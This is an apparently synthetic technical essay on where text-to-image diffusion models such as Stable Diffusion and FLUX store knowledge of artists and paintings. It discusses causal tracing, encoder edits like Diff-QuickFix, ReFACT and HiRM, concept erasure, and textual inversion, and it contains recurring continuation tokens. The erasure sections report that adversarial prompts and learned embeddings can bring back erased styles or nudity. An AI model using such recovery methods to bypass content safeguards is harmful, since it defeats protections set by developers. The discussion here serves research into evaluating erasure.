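This confirms that the type of generator matters when the encoder is the same. The U-Net still scored much higher than the full-size models, which got 0.2% and 4%. That fits the idea that CLIP caused part of their collapse, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. The experiment also involved only coloured shapes. A network can learn how "red" combines with any shape from a few hundred captions, but it has to learn separately that "Mona" and "Lisa" together name a painting.

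### The same test on the Mona Lisa

Contextless embeddings could show whether the encoder or the generator combines the two words of the name. Spingarn and colleagues report no result for a painting or an artist, so what follows is a prediction.

An experimenter would generate the image from each of three sets of vectors. The first is the encoder's normal output. The second contains the average vector for "Mona" across sentences without "Lisa", such as "my neighbour Mona waters the garden", and the average vector for "Lisa" across sentences without "Mona". The third contains the average vector for each word across unrelated sentences that include the full name. This set extends the bag of words to a longer expression, which Spingarn and colleagues suggest might improve their results.

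| Vectors for the name | If only the encoder can join the words | If the generator can join them |
|---|---|---|
| Normal output | The painting | The painting |
| Each word averaged separately | Some other woman, or two women | The painting |
| Both words averaged within the full name | The painting | The painting |

The second row is decisive. If separately averaged words still produce the painting, the generator has linked the combination to it without the encoder joining the words into a name, and the painting's look presumably comes from the generator too. If they produce some other woman and the third set restores the painting, the generator depends on the encoder to join the name. That would still not show that the encoder holds the painting's appearance, since the joined vectors could be just a label. If the third set fails as well, the averaging has probably damaged the vectors and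 the test is inconclusive.

For FLUX.1, separate averaging will probably fail for most multi-word names. The "gate" example shows that T5 joins such names, and the generator always received the joined vectors in training, so training put little pressure on it to learn each combination. The Mona Lisa may be an exception. "Mona" is uncommon outside the painting's name, so T5 may have linked it to the painting so strongly that the average still carries the association. Generating an image from the averaged "Mona" alone would test this. "American Gothic" is a better test case, since neither of its words suggests the painting by itself.

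The averages must leave out every sentence that contains the full name. The original procedure uses every caption that contains the token, and many captions with "Mona" will be about the Mona Lisa. In T5, the vector at "Mona" would then already include information from "Lisa", and the test would appear to show that the generator joins the words. In FLUX.2, the encoder's one-way mask limits this problem to the vector at "Lisa", which can include information from "Mona" before it.

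The method is of little use for Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL, because contextless vectors failed on the U-Nets even for ordinary prompts. It is also uninformative for artists known by a single word, such as "Rembrandt". Averaging removes the surrounding sentence but keeps everything the encoder holds about Rembrandt, so either the encoder or the image generator could have supplied the style of a convincing picture. Finding out which one did requires changing the name's representation inside the encoder.

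## Tracing and editing names inside the encoder

Researchers have used two methods to change how the encoder processes a name. Causal tracing alters an internal state during a single run without changing the weights. Model editing changes the weights, so every later prompt with that name produces different vectors. Both methods work on single-word names such as "Rembrandt", and both have led researchers to claim to have found where the encoder keeps its knowledge of artists.

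### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Basu and colleagues brought causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023. They compared three kinds of run. In the *clean* run, the model processes a prompt such as "a bicycle in the style of van gogh" as usual. In the *corrupted* run, they add random noise to the stored vectors for "van" and "gogh" before the first layer, and the model no longer draws in Van Gogh's style. A *restored* run starts from the same corrupted vectors, but they overwrite the output of one layer $l$ with its output from the clean run:

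$$a_l^{\text{restored}}=a_l^{\text{clean}}.$$

The model then computes everything after that layer from the repaired output. If the style comes back, they call the restored state *causal*.

They traced the encoder and the U-Net separately. In the encoder, which has 12 attention steps and 12 feed-forward networks, they restored one of these components at a time, at a single token. In the U-Net, which has 70 layers of several types, they restored one layer at a time, across every step of noise removal.

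For styles, they combined 80 everyday objects with Monet, Picasso, Salvador Dalí, Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci, Michelangelo and "baroque", which gave 560 captions. All of these names are famous, so the results may not hold for minor illustrators. Further captions covered objects in particular places, colours, and animals doing things. They measured the *average indirect effect* of restoring a layer,

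$$\text{AIE}=\big|\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}},c)-\text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corrupted}},c)\big|,$$

where $c$ is the caption and each $x$ an image. The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so they could compare layers by the restored image's score alone. The scorer is again a CLIP model, with the circularity that involves.

They found only one causal state in the encoder, the output of the first attention step at the subject's last token ("gogh" in the example). This held for styles, objects, colours and actions. Example images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has an OpenCLIP encoder, followed the same pattern.

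In the U-Net, many layers could each restore the right image, and which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer was causal only for style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle was causal only for actions. Basu and colleagues concluded that knowledge is held in one place in the encoder but spread out in the U-Net.

### What a restored state proves

Restoring a layer could bring Van Gogh back for two reasons. The layer's weights may hold knowledge about him, which its clean output then contains. Or the clean output may only put his name back into the computation, so that other parts of the model can respond to it. Several details of the experiment favour the second explanation.

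One is the order in which the encoder passes information on. The example caption has eight tokens, if "van" and "gogh" count as one each, so 68 positions come after "gogh": the end-of-text token and 67 padding tokens. All of them can draw on the name in every layer, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 relies heavily on these positions, at least for memorised images. After the first attention step, they have drawn on the corrupted name only once. Halfway through the encoder, they have drawn on it six times, and repairing the vector at "gogh" then leaves much of what they have already collected corrupted. An early state would therefore look causal and a late one would not, wherever in the encoder the knowledge is stored.

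The same state was causal for painters, colours, objects and actions. A single attention step is unlikely to store all of these, but every word has to pass through it.

The eleven layers after the restored one then run on repaired input, so the facts about Van Gogh could be stored in any of them, or in the generator. This also resolves an apparent conflict with *Diffusion Lens*, in which recognisable celebrities appeared only in images from the last layers. A name enters the computation in the first layer, but the encoder may need the later layers to turn it into vectors the generator can use.

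The same weakness is clearer in the U-Net results. The first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so within a step it receives no text input. Its output can differ between the clean and corrupted runs only because earlier steps have already begun turning the clean run's latent into a Van Gogh. Restoring the layer copies parts of that half-finished picture into the corrupted run, which works even if the layer stores no knowledge of Van Gogh.

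In another experiment, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In their examples, restoring one early U-Net block still brought back the requested object. They take this to suggest that some layers act as signatures of visual attributes. But the copied activations came from a run with the full prompt, so they contained that run's results regardless of which weights had produced them.

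A useful control would be to trace a learned embedding, a vector fitted to pictures of an object the encoder never trained on. The encoder's layers can't hold knowledge of that object, so if the trace still points to the first attention step at the last subject token, that location only marks where names enter the encoder. If the trace points elsewhere, the original result becomes better evidence of storage.

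### The single state is missing from newer models

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the trace on more models. They found the single causal state again in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd. Only about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal state. They infer that the single state appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder on its own.

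The design of these models may explain the missing state. Stable Diffusion XL encodes every name with two CLIP encoders, and its U-Net uses both outputs. Restoring a state in only one encoder leaves the other's vectors corrupted. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder has no one-way mask, so information about a name can end up at tokens before or after it. In FLUX, Kaplan and colleagues found no simple rule for which T5 token carries this information. A trace that restores the last subject token may therefore miss it. So the missing state is not evidence that these encoders hold less knowledge of Van Gogh than the one in Stable Diffusion 1.

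In the 2024 study, Basu and colleagues then tried a method that does not change the encoder's internal states. They gave most of the U-Net's cross-attention layers the vectors for "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but gave a few adjacent layers the vectors for a version of the prompt without his name. If the style disappeared, they counted those few layers as controlling it.

Changing the attribute took two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, starting at layer 8, and three of the 70 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL, starting at layer 45. Five people checked 132 pairs of images from several models, and 92.58% of their judgements were that the attribute had changed. The location was less consistent in DeepFloyd, where the controlling layers started at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" but at layer 12 for "The President of the United States".

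They also edited the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the controlling layers, so that the U-Net would treat an artist's name like a more general prompt. This weakened the artist's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, to a lesser extent, in 2.1 and XL. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching off just 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in those layers' keys and values also weakened an artist's style, but it reduced image quality somewhat.

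Stable Diffusion 1.5 has at least two places where a small change removes Van Gogh's style: the first layer of the text encoder and a few cross-attention layers of the U-Net. These are more likely to be steps in turning his name into a picture than places where his style is stored. If removing the style at a place showed that it was stored there, it would have to be stored in both.

### Diff-QuickFix: redirecting a name in the first layer

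Basu and colleagues used their tracing result to design an edit for the encoder, called Diff-QuickFix. It changes one matrix, the output projection $W_{\text{out}}$ of the first attention step. To remove Van Gogh, they pair his name with a more general term, such as "painting", and look for new weights that treat the first like the second:

$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2 .$$

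Here $W'$ is the original matrix. The *key* $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of the name in caption pair $i$. The *target* $v_i$ is what the original matrix produces for the replacement term. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, it has an exact solution, which takes less than a second to compute:

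$$W=\Big(\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The formula is easier to follow with single numbers in place of vectors and matrices. Let the old weight be 2, the key 3, the target 2 and the penalty 1. The original output for this name is $2\times 3=6$, and the new weight is

$$W=\frac{1\cdot 2+2\cdot 3}{1+3^2}=0.8 .$$

The output for the name falls from 6 to $0.8\times 3=2.4$, most of the way to the target of 2. But an unrelated name with a key of 1 uses the same weight, so its output also falls from 2 to 0.8.

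In a real encoder, the keys have many dimensions, which gives the edit room to leave other names alone. For a single pair, the output for another key $q$ changes by

$$Wq-W'q=\frac{k\cdot q}{\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2}\,(v-W'k).$$

If a name's key is at right angles to Van Gogh's ($k\cdot q=0$), the edit leaves its output unchanged. The more the two keys overlap, the more the output changes. When keys are single numbers, they all lie along the same line, so the edit changes every name's output.

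When Basu and colleagues removed one concept at a time, the CLIPScores for nine other concepts stayed essentially the same. Removing Van Gogh, for example, did not lower the score for Monet. They also updated facts, such as who the President of the United States is. The score for the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the current one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

The largest test removed the styles of 50 artists at once, including Botticelli, Raphael, Monet and Andy Warhol. The CLIPScore between the images and the artists' names fell clearly, from 0.29 to 0.21, but it's hard to say how much style was left because the paper doesn't report how a plain landscape scores against the same names. The paper also checked the effect on other concepts only for single edits. Fifty edits are more likely to disturb other artists, since a new key has to avoid overlapping with fifty others.

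The formula uses only the vectors for two pieces of text, so the edit would succeed even on an arbitrary label. The edit's failures are more informative. After Basu and colleagues removed Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry night painting" still bypassed the edit because it shares no tokens with "Van Gogh" and so produces a different key in the first layer. When they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris. In both cases, the model could still draw what they had removed when given a different phrase.

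The edit worked on most paraphrases, including "a house in the style of tormented Dutch artist". But such a prompt is a fair test only if the unedited model produces Van Gogh's style from it. For the Mona Lisa, "La Gioconda" would be the obvious prompt to try after an edit, if it produces the painting before the edit.

### ReFACT: the same kind of edit in a later layer

Language-model researchers had earlier located facts in the feed-forward networks of middle layers, not in attention. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) applied that idea to the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method changes the second matrix of one layer's feed-forward network, or 0.24% of the model's parameters.

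Suppose that "The Prince of Wales" should produce Prince William, where the unedited model draws Prince Charles. The key $k_*$ is the average vector at "Wales" over several prompts that contain the title. The method then searches for the value $v_*$ that this layer would have to output at "Wales" for the whole encoder to give the right result. With $E_v(s)$ for the end-of-text embedding of the title $s$ when the layer outputs $v$, the search solves

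$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \frac{\exp\big(d(E_v(s),E(x_1))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(d(E_v(s),E(x_j))\big)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors, $x_1$ is "Prince William", and the other $x_j$ are texts to stay away from, such as "Prince Charles" and "a cat". The last step inserts the new pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and it reduces the change along directions that other words use often. The product $\hat W k_*$ is exactly $v_*$, whereas the penalty prevents Diff-QuickFix from fully reaching its target.

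Arad and colleagues built a dataset called RoAD to test such edits. Its 100 entries, 90 of them for testing, cover who fills a role or what a thing looks like. Each entry has five related prompts whose images should change after the edit and five similar prompts whose images should stay the same. If an edit changes who the Prince of Wales is, images for "Heir apparent to the British throne" should change, but images for "Prince Harry" should not. They generated images with 25 random seeds and used a large CLIP model to decide whether each image was closer to the new description or the old one.

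*Efficacy* is the success rate on the edited prompt, *generality* is the success rate on the related prompts, and *specificity* is the share of similar prompts that stayed the same.

| Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.15% | 3.76% | 99.36% |
| Edited in the U-Net's cross-attention (TIME) | 52.18% | 42.74% | 75.36% |
| Edited in the encoder (ReFACT) | 93.38% | 86.80% | 95.44% |
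| Unedited, with the new fact written into the prompt | 98.13% | 96.68% | 99.36% |

Editing the encoder works almost as well as stating the new fact in every prompt. The gap between ReFACT and TIME doesn't by itself show that the facts are in the encoder, because it may reflect differences between the methods as much as where they make their edits. TIME was designed for edits such as turning "roses" into "blue roses", where the old and new prompts share words, and Arad and colleagues had to adapt it to RoAD. Image scoring is also lenient, because a picture only has to look more like William than like Charles.

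### Which layer matters

Arad and colleagues chose which layer to edit by trial. On the validation set of RoAD, efficacy was 100% at every layer from 0 to 9 and 99.6% at layer 10. The geometric mean of generality and specificity ranged from 0.878 at layer 5 to 0.955 at layer 7. On a second dataset, which changes single attributes such as the colour of roses, layer 9 was best. The RoAD validation set has only ten entries, so the ranking of the layers is weak evidence, but edits clearly worked at all of them.

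This conflicts with the claim that only the first layer matters. Basu and colleagues had applied Diff-QuickFix to the attention steps of layers 1 to 11 and found that the images did not change as intended. They took this to confirm that the first layer is special.

However, ReFACT's edit is stronger than Diff-QuickFix's. When applied at a later layer, Diff-QuickFix gives "Van Gogh" the attention output that "painting" would have had there. By then, the vector at that token also contains the earlier layers' outputs, and the tokens after the name have already attended to it. ReFACT searches for an output that corrects the final result, so it can compensate for both effects. If a Diff-QuickFix edit at layer 7 fails, it may be only because the edit was too weak.

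The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes another method that edits the encoder outside its first attention step. It uses four real images of a concept to retrain the encoder's feed-forward networks and final self-attention layers. It works well for some concepts but less well for abstract ones. Together, these methods have removed or replaced concepts by editing the start, middle and end of the encoder.

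This is to be expected when layers work in sequence. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 2, so an input of 1 gives 6. Changing the first layer's factor to 1.5 or the second layer's factor to 1 would give 3 instead. Since both edits work, the success of either one doesn't show which layer was responsible for the 6.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found this kind of gap in language models. The strength of the causal tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well edits to that layer changed a fact. An edit adds something new to the computation, which can override or redirect knowledge stored elsewhere. Changing the model's answer by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is stored in that layer.

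### What edits reveal about the encoder's own knowledge

The way an edit spreads to other names can reveal facts that the encoder holds, even though a successful edit doesn't show where knowledge is stored. When Arad and colleagues edited "apple" to look like an avocado, the images for "Granny Smith" changed too. An edit of "a cat" spread to "kitten". An edit affects a prompt only if the prompt's key resembles the edited one. "Granny Smith" shares no word with "apple", so the encoder must have given the two similar vectors by the edited layer, which means it had learned that a Granny Smith is an apple.

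"Starry night painting" behaved in the opposite way after the Diff-QuickFix edit. In the first attention step, a name's key still depends mostly on its own tokens, so the keys for "Starry Night" and "Van Gogh" have little in common. A later layer might have brought them closer together.

This suggests a test for names of artworks. A researcher could edit "Mona Lisa" at each layer in turn, so that it produces a landscape, and check which edits also change the image for "La Gioconda". If only edits from, say, layer 6 onwards change it, the encoder has linked the two titles by that layer. The "La Gioconda" prompt should contain no words from the edited phrase, and an Italian title for another portrait should serve as a control.

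The RoAD results don't settle this question. Most of the related prompts in the Prince of Wales entry contain the edited title word for word, as in "The Prince of Wales in the park". The generality score of 86.80% therefore includes both easy cases and informative ones. The "Granny Smith" and "kitten" results are selected examples.

ReFACT also comes closest so far to changing one attribute of a name while leaving the rest unchanged. On the dataset of single attributes, its efficacy was 98.19%, but its specificity was only 79.18%. Faces were the main difficulty. When Arad and colleagues added glasses to a celebrity, the edit often changed the whole face, and editing a different layer helped only slightly or not at all. TIME, which edits the U-Net, preserved the face better.

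One explanation is that the encoder mixes a person's identity with their accessories in the vector. Another is that the edit moves the vector too far from the one the generator learned for that face. The same problem could affect the Mona Lisa, because even a small change to her face would make her somebody else.

In side experiments, ReFACT could not link a role to a person the model didn't know. Arad and colleagues first had to teach the model the person's face with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the model on a few pictures, before they could link the role to that person. In this respect, the edit redirects a name to something the model can already draw.

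They also replaced the target text with a picture, using CLIP's image encoder. When they edited "a doctor" towards a photograph of a female doctor, the generated doctors all had a similar haircut, hair colour, skin colour and pose. So the vectors that the generator receives can carry fairly specific visual details, even without a name for them. But these details came from the photograph, so the experiment doesn't show how much detail the text encoder adds for a name like "Mona Lisa".

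### HiRM: editing the first layer to change the last

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, combined early and late layers in a method called HiRM. It trains only the first block of the CLIP encoder, but defines success in the last one. For a prompt that names the unwanted style, it minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t^{(12)}-s_t\big\rVert^2 ,$$

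where $h_t^{(12)}$ is the last block's vector at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the vector that a harmless phrase has at the same position. For styles, the phrase was "An image in photo style". A second version uses random vectors in place of $s_t$.

They had a practical reason for this arrangement. When they defined the target in the first block as well, the encoder lost much of its general ability. In tests on removing nudity, the CLIPScore for everyday captions fell from about 31 to 18.7, whereas it stayed at 30.1 with the target in the last block and the same trainable weights. If the first block held each concept as a separate entry, scrambling one entry would not do such damage. The result suggests that the first block's weights serve many words at once, as one would expect of a layer that every name passes through.

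Lee and colleagues tested styles on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures in many labelled styles. A classifier trained on the same pictures then classifies the images the model generates. The table gives their results for five styles, using the version of HiRM that aims at a harmless phrase.

| Removed style | Images no longer classified as that style | Accuracy on other styles | Accuracy on objects |
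|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 95.0% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| Cartoon | 100.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Crayon | 100.0% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Bricks | 100.0% | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| Dapple | 100.0% | 94.3% | 99.0% |

After HiRM removed a style, 96.2% of the images no longer counted as that style, averaged over the benchmark's styles. The older Diff-QuickFix reached 96.4% on the same benchmark, so HiRM has no clear advantage for styles.

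Lee and colleagues also compared the encoder's 50 most active neurons before and after removing Van Gogh. The overlap for his name fell to 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last, while the overlap for the other 50 styles stayed high. The edit therefore mainly changed the encoder's response to his name.

CLIP may well have learned the ordinary meaning of "dapple", but the benchmark's "Dapple" style comes from the fine-tuning pictures. If fine-tuning left the encoder frozen, as is common, only the U-Net can have learned that style, yet editing the encoder removed it completely. So removing a style by editing the encoder is no evidence that the encoder held it. The same applies to Van Gogh, especially since the benchmark's fine-tuning pictures also include a style with his name.

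### Moving an edited encoder to another model

Because HiRM doesn't change the generator, its edited encoder can be used in another model that has the same text encoder. Lee and colleagues put it into a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose U-Net had been fine-tuned to make more attractive pictures. In their examples, the edited encoder removed dogs or frogs but kept cats, rabbits and lakes.

They also put the edited CLIP encoder into FLUX.1 without further training. They left FLUX.1's T5 encoder unchanged, so the edit could act only through CLIP's pooled vector. They measured this transfer for nudity but not for artists. On a set of prompts designed to get past such edits, the share of images with nudity fell from 88.42% to 37.89%. On I2P, a benchmark of general harmful prompts, it fell from 4.49% to 3.23%. The CLIPScore for everyday captions stayed at 0.308.

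An encoder edited with Diff-QuickFix transferred less well, with 57.89% on the first set and almost no change on the second (4.44%). An edit that works in one generator can therefore lose much of its effect in another, even when both use the same encoder.

The partial success in FLUX.1 shows that the pooled vector influences whether the concept appears, even though T5 still supplies the full prompt. But the version of HiRM used here pushes the vectors towards random directions, so FLUX.1 may generate less nudity because the altered pooled vector disrupts the image generally, rather than because the vector has lost one specific piece of information. Lee and colleagues observed that the scenes mostly kept their layout and background, which makes general disruption less likely.

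Editing both the encoder and the generator worked better than editing either alone. On the first set of prompts, an established method that fine-tunes the generator reduced nudity in FLUX.1 to 41.05%, and adding the edited encoder reduced it to 12.63%. Each edit must have blocked some prompts that the other did not.

The CLIP edit will probably have a weaker effect on artists in FLUX.1, because a painter's name also reaches the generator through T5. Kaplan and colleagues found that a single T5 token is usually enough for FLUX to draw an item. If Van Gogh's style survives in FLUX.1 after the CLIP edit, T5's vectors are the likely reason. Repeating the experiment with both encoders edited would test this.

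Even if an edit to the encoder carried over perfectly from one generator to another, that would prove only that both depend on the encoder's vector for the name. Two generators trained on the same CLIP encoder have each learned to link its vector for "Van Gogh" to his style. An edit that moves the vector would break that link in both, even if the vector were only a label and each generator had learned his brushwork from its own training pictures.

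Stronger evidence would come from an edit that adds information about an artist. Suppose a generator was trained without a certain painter's name in its captions and doesn't produce his style when given the name. Researchers could edit the encoder to associate the name with the right period and movement, without using a similar artist's name as the target. If this generator and a second one, also trained without the name, then both produced the same plausible style for it, the encoder's vectors would be carrying the information. None of these editing studies has tried this with an artist.

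Diff-QuickFix and HiRM leave every weight in the generator, the U-Net, unchanged, including any that produce Van Gogh's swirling skies. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the removed concepts remain in the U-Net and that an optimised prompt could still bring them out.

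## Testing the generator without the name

Encoder edits change how a model responds to a name. The reverse test leaves out the name and gives the generator another cue, such as a vector fitted to photographs of the Mona Lisa, to check whether it draws the painting. If it does, the painting's appearance may be stored in the generator's own weights, regardless of how the encoder represents the words "Mona Lisa".

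### Fitting a vector to a picture

The standard method is *textual inversion*, which people mostly use to make a model draw something of their own, such as their dog. It adds an invented word to the prompt and searches for the vector that makes this word produce the example pictures. The result is a *learned embedding*. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, write the search as

$$e^*=\arg\min_{e}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon,x_t}\Big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,[c,e])\rVert^2\Big].$$

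Here $x_t$ is the latent of an example picture with noise $\epsilon$ added, $t$ is the stage of noise removal, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of the noise, and $[c,e]$ is the text input for the prompt $c$ with the vector $e$ inserted. Developers use the same squared error to train a generator, but in textual inversion the generator's weights stay frozen and only $e$ changes. Each step adds noise to the picture, measures the error in the generator's prediction of that noise, and adjusts $e$ to reduce the error slightly. Weng and colleagues used 1,500 steps per picture.

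The text encoder normally stays frozen too. In the usual version, $e$ replaces a stored token vector at the encoder's input, and the invented word passes through all the encoder's layers, so a success still depends on the encoder. To test the generator alone, one has to insert the fitted vector after the encoder, in the table of vectors that the generator receives, and fill the other positions with the vectors of an empty prompt.

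### Pictures the generator can't have learned

Textual inversion works for a stranger's dog, whose markings are nowhere in the generator's weights, so the fitted vector must carry information about the markings. A vector fitted to the Mona Lisa could carry information about the painting in the same way. A good likeness therefore doesn't by itself show that the generator had learned the work.

A larger learned embedding can carry more information. One vector in Stable Diffusion 1 has 768 numbers, while the latent for a picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384. An experimenter who fits all 77 positions can adjust 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the latent contains. The text input could then in principle encode the whole picture, so fitting a single vector is a stricter test of the generator.

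The test also needs a control group of works made after the developers collected the training data. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in 2022, these could be portraits painted in 2024. Like the Mona Lisa, each should show one woman at half length, and the fitting should use the same number of photographs and steps. Suppose the copy-detection similarity reaches 0.70 for the Mona Lisa. If it averages 0.65 for twenty new portraits, the vector probably supplied most of the likeness. If it averages only 0.30, the generator must have contributed much more to the likeness of the Mona Lisa than to that of the new portraits.

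Recent portraits may also be harder to fit because the generator has learned more about Renaissance painting in general than about how people paint now. A Renaissance portrait that nobody had photographed before 2024 would be a fairer comparison, though few exist.

One can also fit the vector to only part of the painting, such as the face and hands. If the generator then adds the winding road on the left and the bridge on the right, those details can't have come from the vector.

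### What comes back after erasure

Most measurements of this kind come from work on concept erasure, where researchers test whether a model has lost a concept or only stopped responding to its name. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish *destruction-based removal*, which makes the generator unlikely to produce the look by any method, from *guidance-based avoidance*, which breaks the link between the name and the look.

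One study tested seven methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. When the prompt contained the erased concept's name, a classifier found the concept in at most 4.4% of the images. When a learned embedding replaced the name, the figure ranged from 0.6% to 71.2%, depending on the method.

The differences between methods hint at where the generator stores a concept. UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention weights, through which text enters the U-Net. After these edits, learned embeddings brought the concept back in 71.2% and 65.9% of images, respectively. After ESD-u, which fine-tunes the U-Net's weights more broadly, they did so in 31.8%. This pattern is consistent with cross-attention mainly connecting the name to a look that other layers produce. However, the methods also differ in their training objectives, so the comparison doesn't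 isolate the effect of which weights were changed.

The lowest figure, 0.6%, came from gradient ascent, which directly trains the generator to make the concept less likely. This shows that a learned embedding can't make every generator draw every concept. But gradient ascent also reduced accuracy on unrelated concepts to 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE, so some of the failures may have occurred because the generator had become worse at drawing in general.

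Weng and colleagues ran a similar test with three methods that edit the generator. Their ten concepts were everyday objects such as airplanes and dogs, not artists or artworks. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested object for 96.1% of prompts. The table gives the percentage of images that contained the object after erasure.

| Erasure method | From the object's name | From a vector fitted to the erased model | From a vector fitted to the original model |
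|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 91.1% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 90.4% | 35.7% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 56.0% | 12.4% |

Vectors fitted to the original model worked much worse in the models edited to erase an object, but vectors fitted to the edited models usually brought the object back. The edits had therefore changed how the generator responds to text vectors more than what it can draw. Weng and colleagues likewise conclude that current erasure methods disrupt the alignment between text and image without fully removing the concept.

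Objects are an easy case, however, because a generator that has lost "dog" can still draw wolves and cats, and a fitted vector might combine their features into a dog. Combining features of other pictures would not give the exact face of the Mona Lisa. So we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a fitted vector would recover an erased painting.

Recovering an erased object is weaker evidence when the test starts from a picture of it. Weng and colleagues derived the starting noise from such a picture, and with an empty prompt all three erased models drew the object in more than 92% of images. But that noise contains information about the picture. *TINA+* (2026) found that a related procedure can produce recognisable pictures of the target even with a randomly initialised generator, which has learned nothing. Any test that starts from an image should include such a generator as a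 control.

Lu and colleagues also tried image cues on artworks. When concepts were erased with a method called Task Vector, learned embeddings brought them back in only 6.2% of images. But when the erased model filled in a masked part of *The Starry Night*, the result was still recognisable as the painting. This is better evidence than regenerating the whole image, because the missing part is not in the input. How much better depends on what the mask covers, since any capable generator can continue a swirling sky, but it must have learned the painting to put the crescent moon back in the right corner.

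### What survives an edit to the encoder

An edit to the encoder is a simpler case because it leaves the generator unchanged. Given the same text vectors and seed, the generator draws the same image as before, so a suitable vector inserted after the encoder must still produce Van Gogh's style.

Van Gogh's style survives the edit to the encoder, which shows that the model can produce it from a suitable vector without relying on the edited weights. The style could still come from either the generator or the vector. Before the edit, the encoder might have put a partial description of his brushwork into the vector for his name, and a learned vector might contain such a description too. Comparing him with a painter whose first works appeared after the training data was collected would separate these explanations. If learned vectors work much better for Van Gogh, the generator must hold something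 about his style that it lacks for the newer painter.

Another test measures how little of the vector the generator needs to reproduce a painting. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one of about a million names, but not to describe a painting. Keeping only the sign of each of the vector's 768 numbers, then rescaling the vector to its original length, leaves 768 bits, or 96 bytes, about as much as a short sentence of text. If the generator still produced the painting in detail, most of that detail would have come from the generator itself. A failure would mean little, because the generator was never trained on such crude vectors.

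### Where artists' names act in a diffusion transformer

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the generator an artist's look might originate, using three models. One of them, PixArt-α, has 28 transformer blocks and takes its text vectors from T5, which was never trained on pictures.

For each block, they measured how much the tokens of an artist's name contribute to the image:

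$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\rVert_2 .$$

A block runs $H$ attention steps, called heads, in parallel. In head $h$, $\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight of text token $j$ at image position $i$, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the token's value, and $W^{h}_{o}$ converts that value into an update to the image. The score is therefore the size of the update one token makes at one position. Zarei and colleagues averaged this score over positions, prompts and seeds to rank the blocks.

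They then generated the images again, giving the $K$ highest-ranked blocks a version of the prompt without the artist's name. The other blocks still received the full prompt. They used a network trained to compare styles to check whether the artist's style was still identifiable.

With $K=4$, the styles of about 80% of the artists were no longer identifiable. Picasso typically required 6 to 8 blocks and Van Gogh about 12. These counts depend on the threshold for "identifiable". Replacing the prompt in six blocks lowered the average style score only from 0.848 to 0.778. A search of every run of six adjacent blocks found one that lowered it to 0.767, only slightly further than the blocks chosen by the ranking.

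The experiment withholds the name from certain blocks but leaves their weights in place. It therefore shows which blocks take in the name from the text, and those may not be the blocks that store the look. If block 10 takes in "Picasso" and block 20 turns that signal into Cubist shapes, withholding the name from block 10 would stop the style even though block 20 stores the shapes. The experiment by Basu and colleagues that gave a few U-Net layers a different prompt has the same limitation.

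Van Gogh's higher count also doesn't necessarily mean that his style is stored in more places. He appears in very many captions, so the generator may have learned to produce his style from a weak signal. Preventing the style would then require withholding his name from more blocks, even if only a few layers produced the brushwork.

### Famous pictures and memorisation

With very famous works, the generator may be reproducing one particular training image. Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023), in *Memory Triggers*, looked for this in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took about 90,000 images from LAION-400M with "Van Gogh" in their captions, grouped the near-identical ones, and listed the most common caption words in each group. In one large group, these included "almond" and "blossoming", for his painting *Almond Blossom*, and in another they included "starry" and "night".

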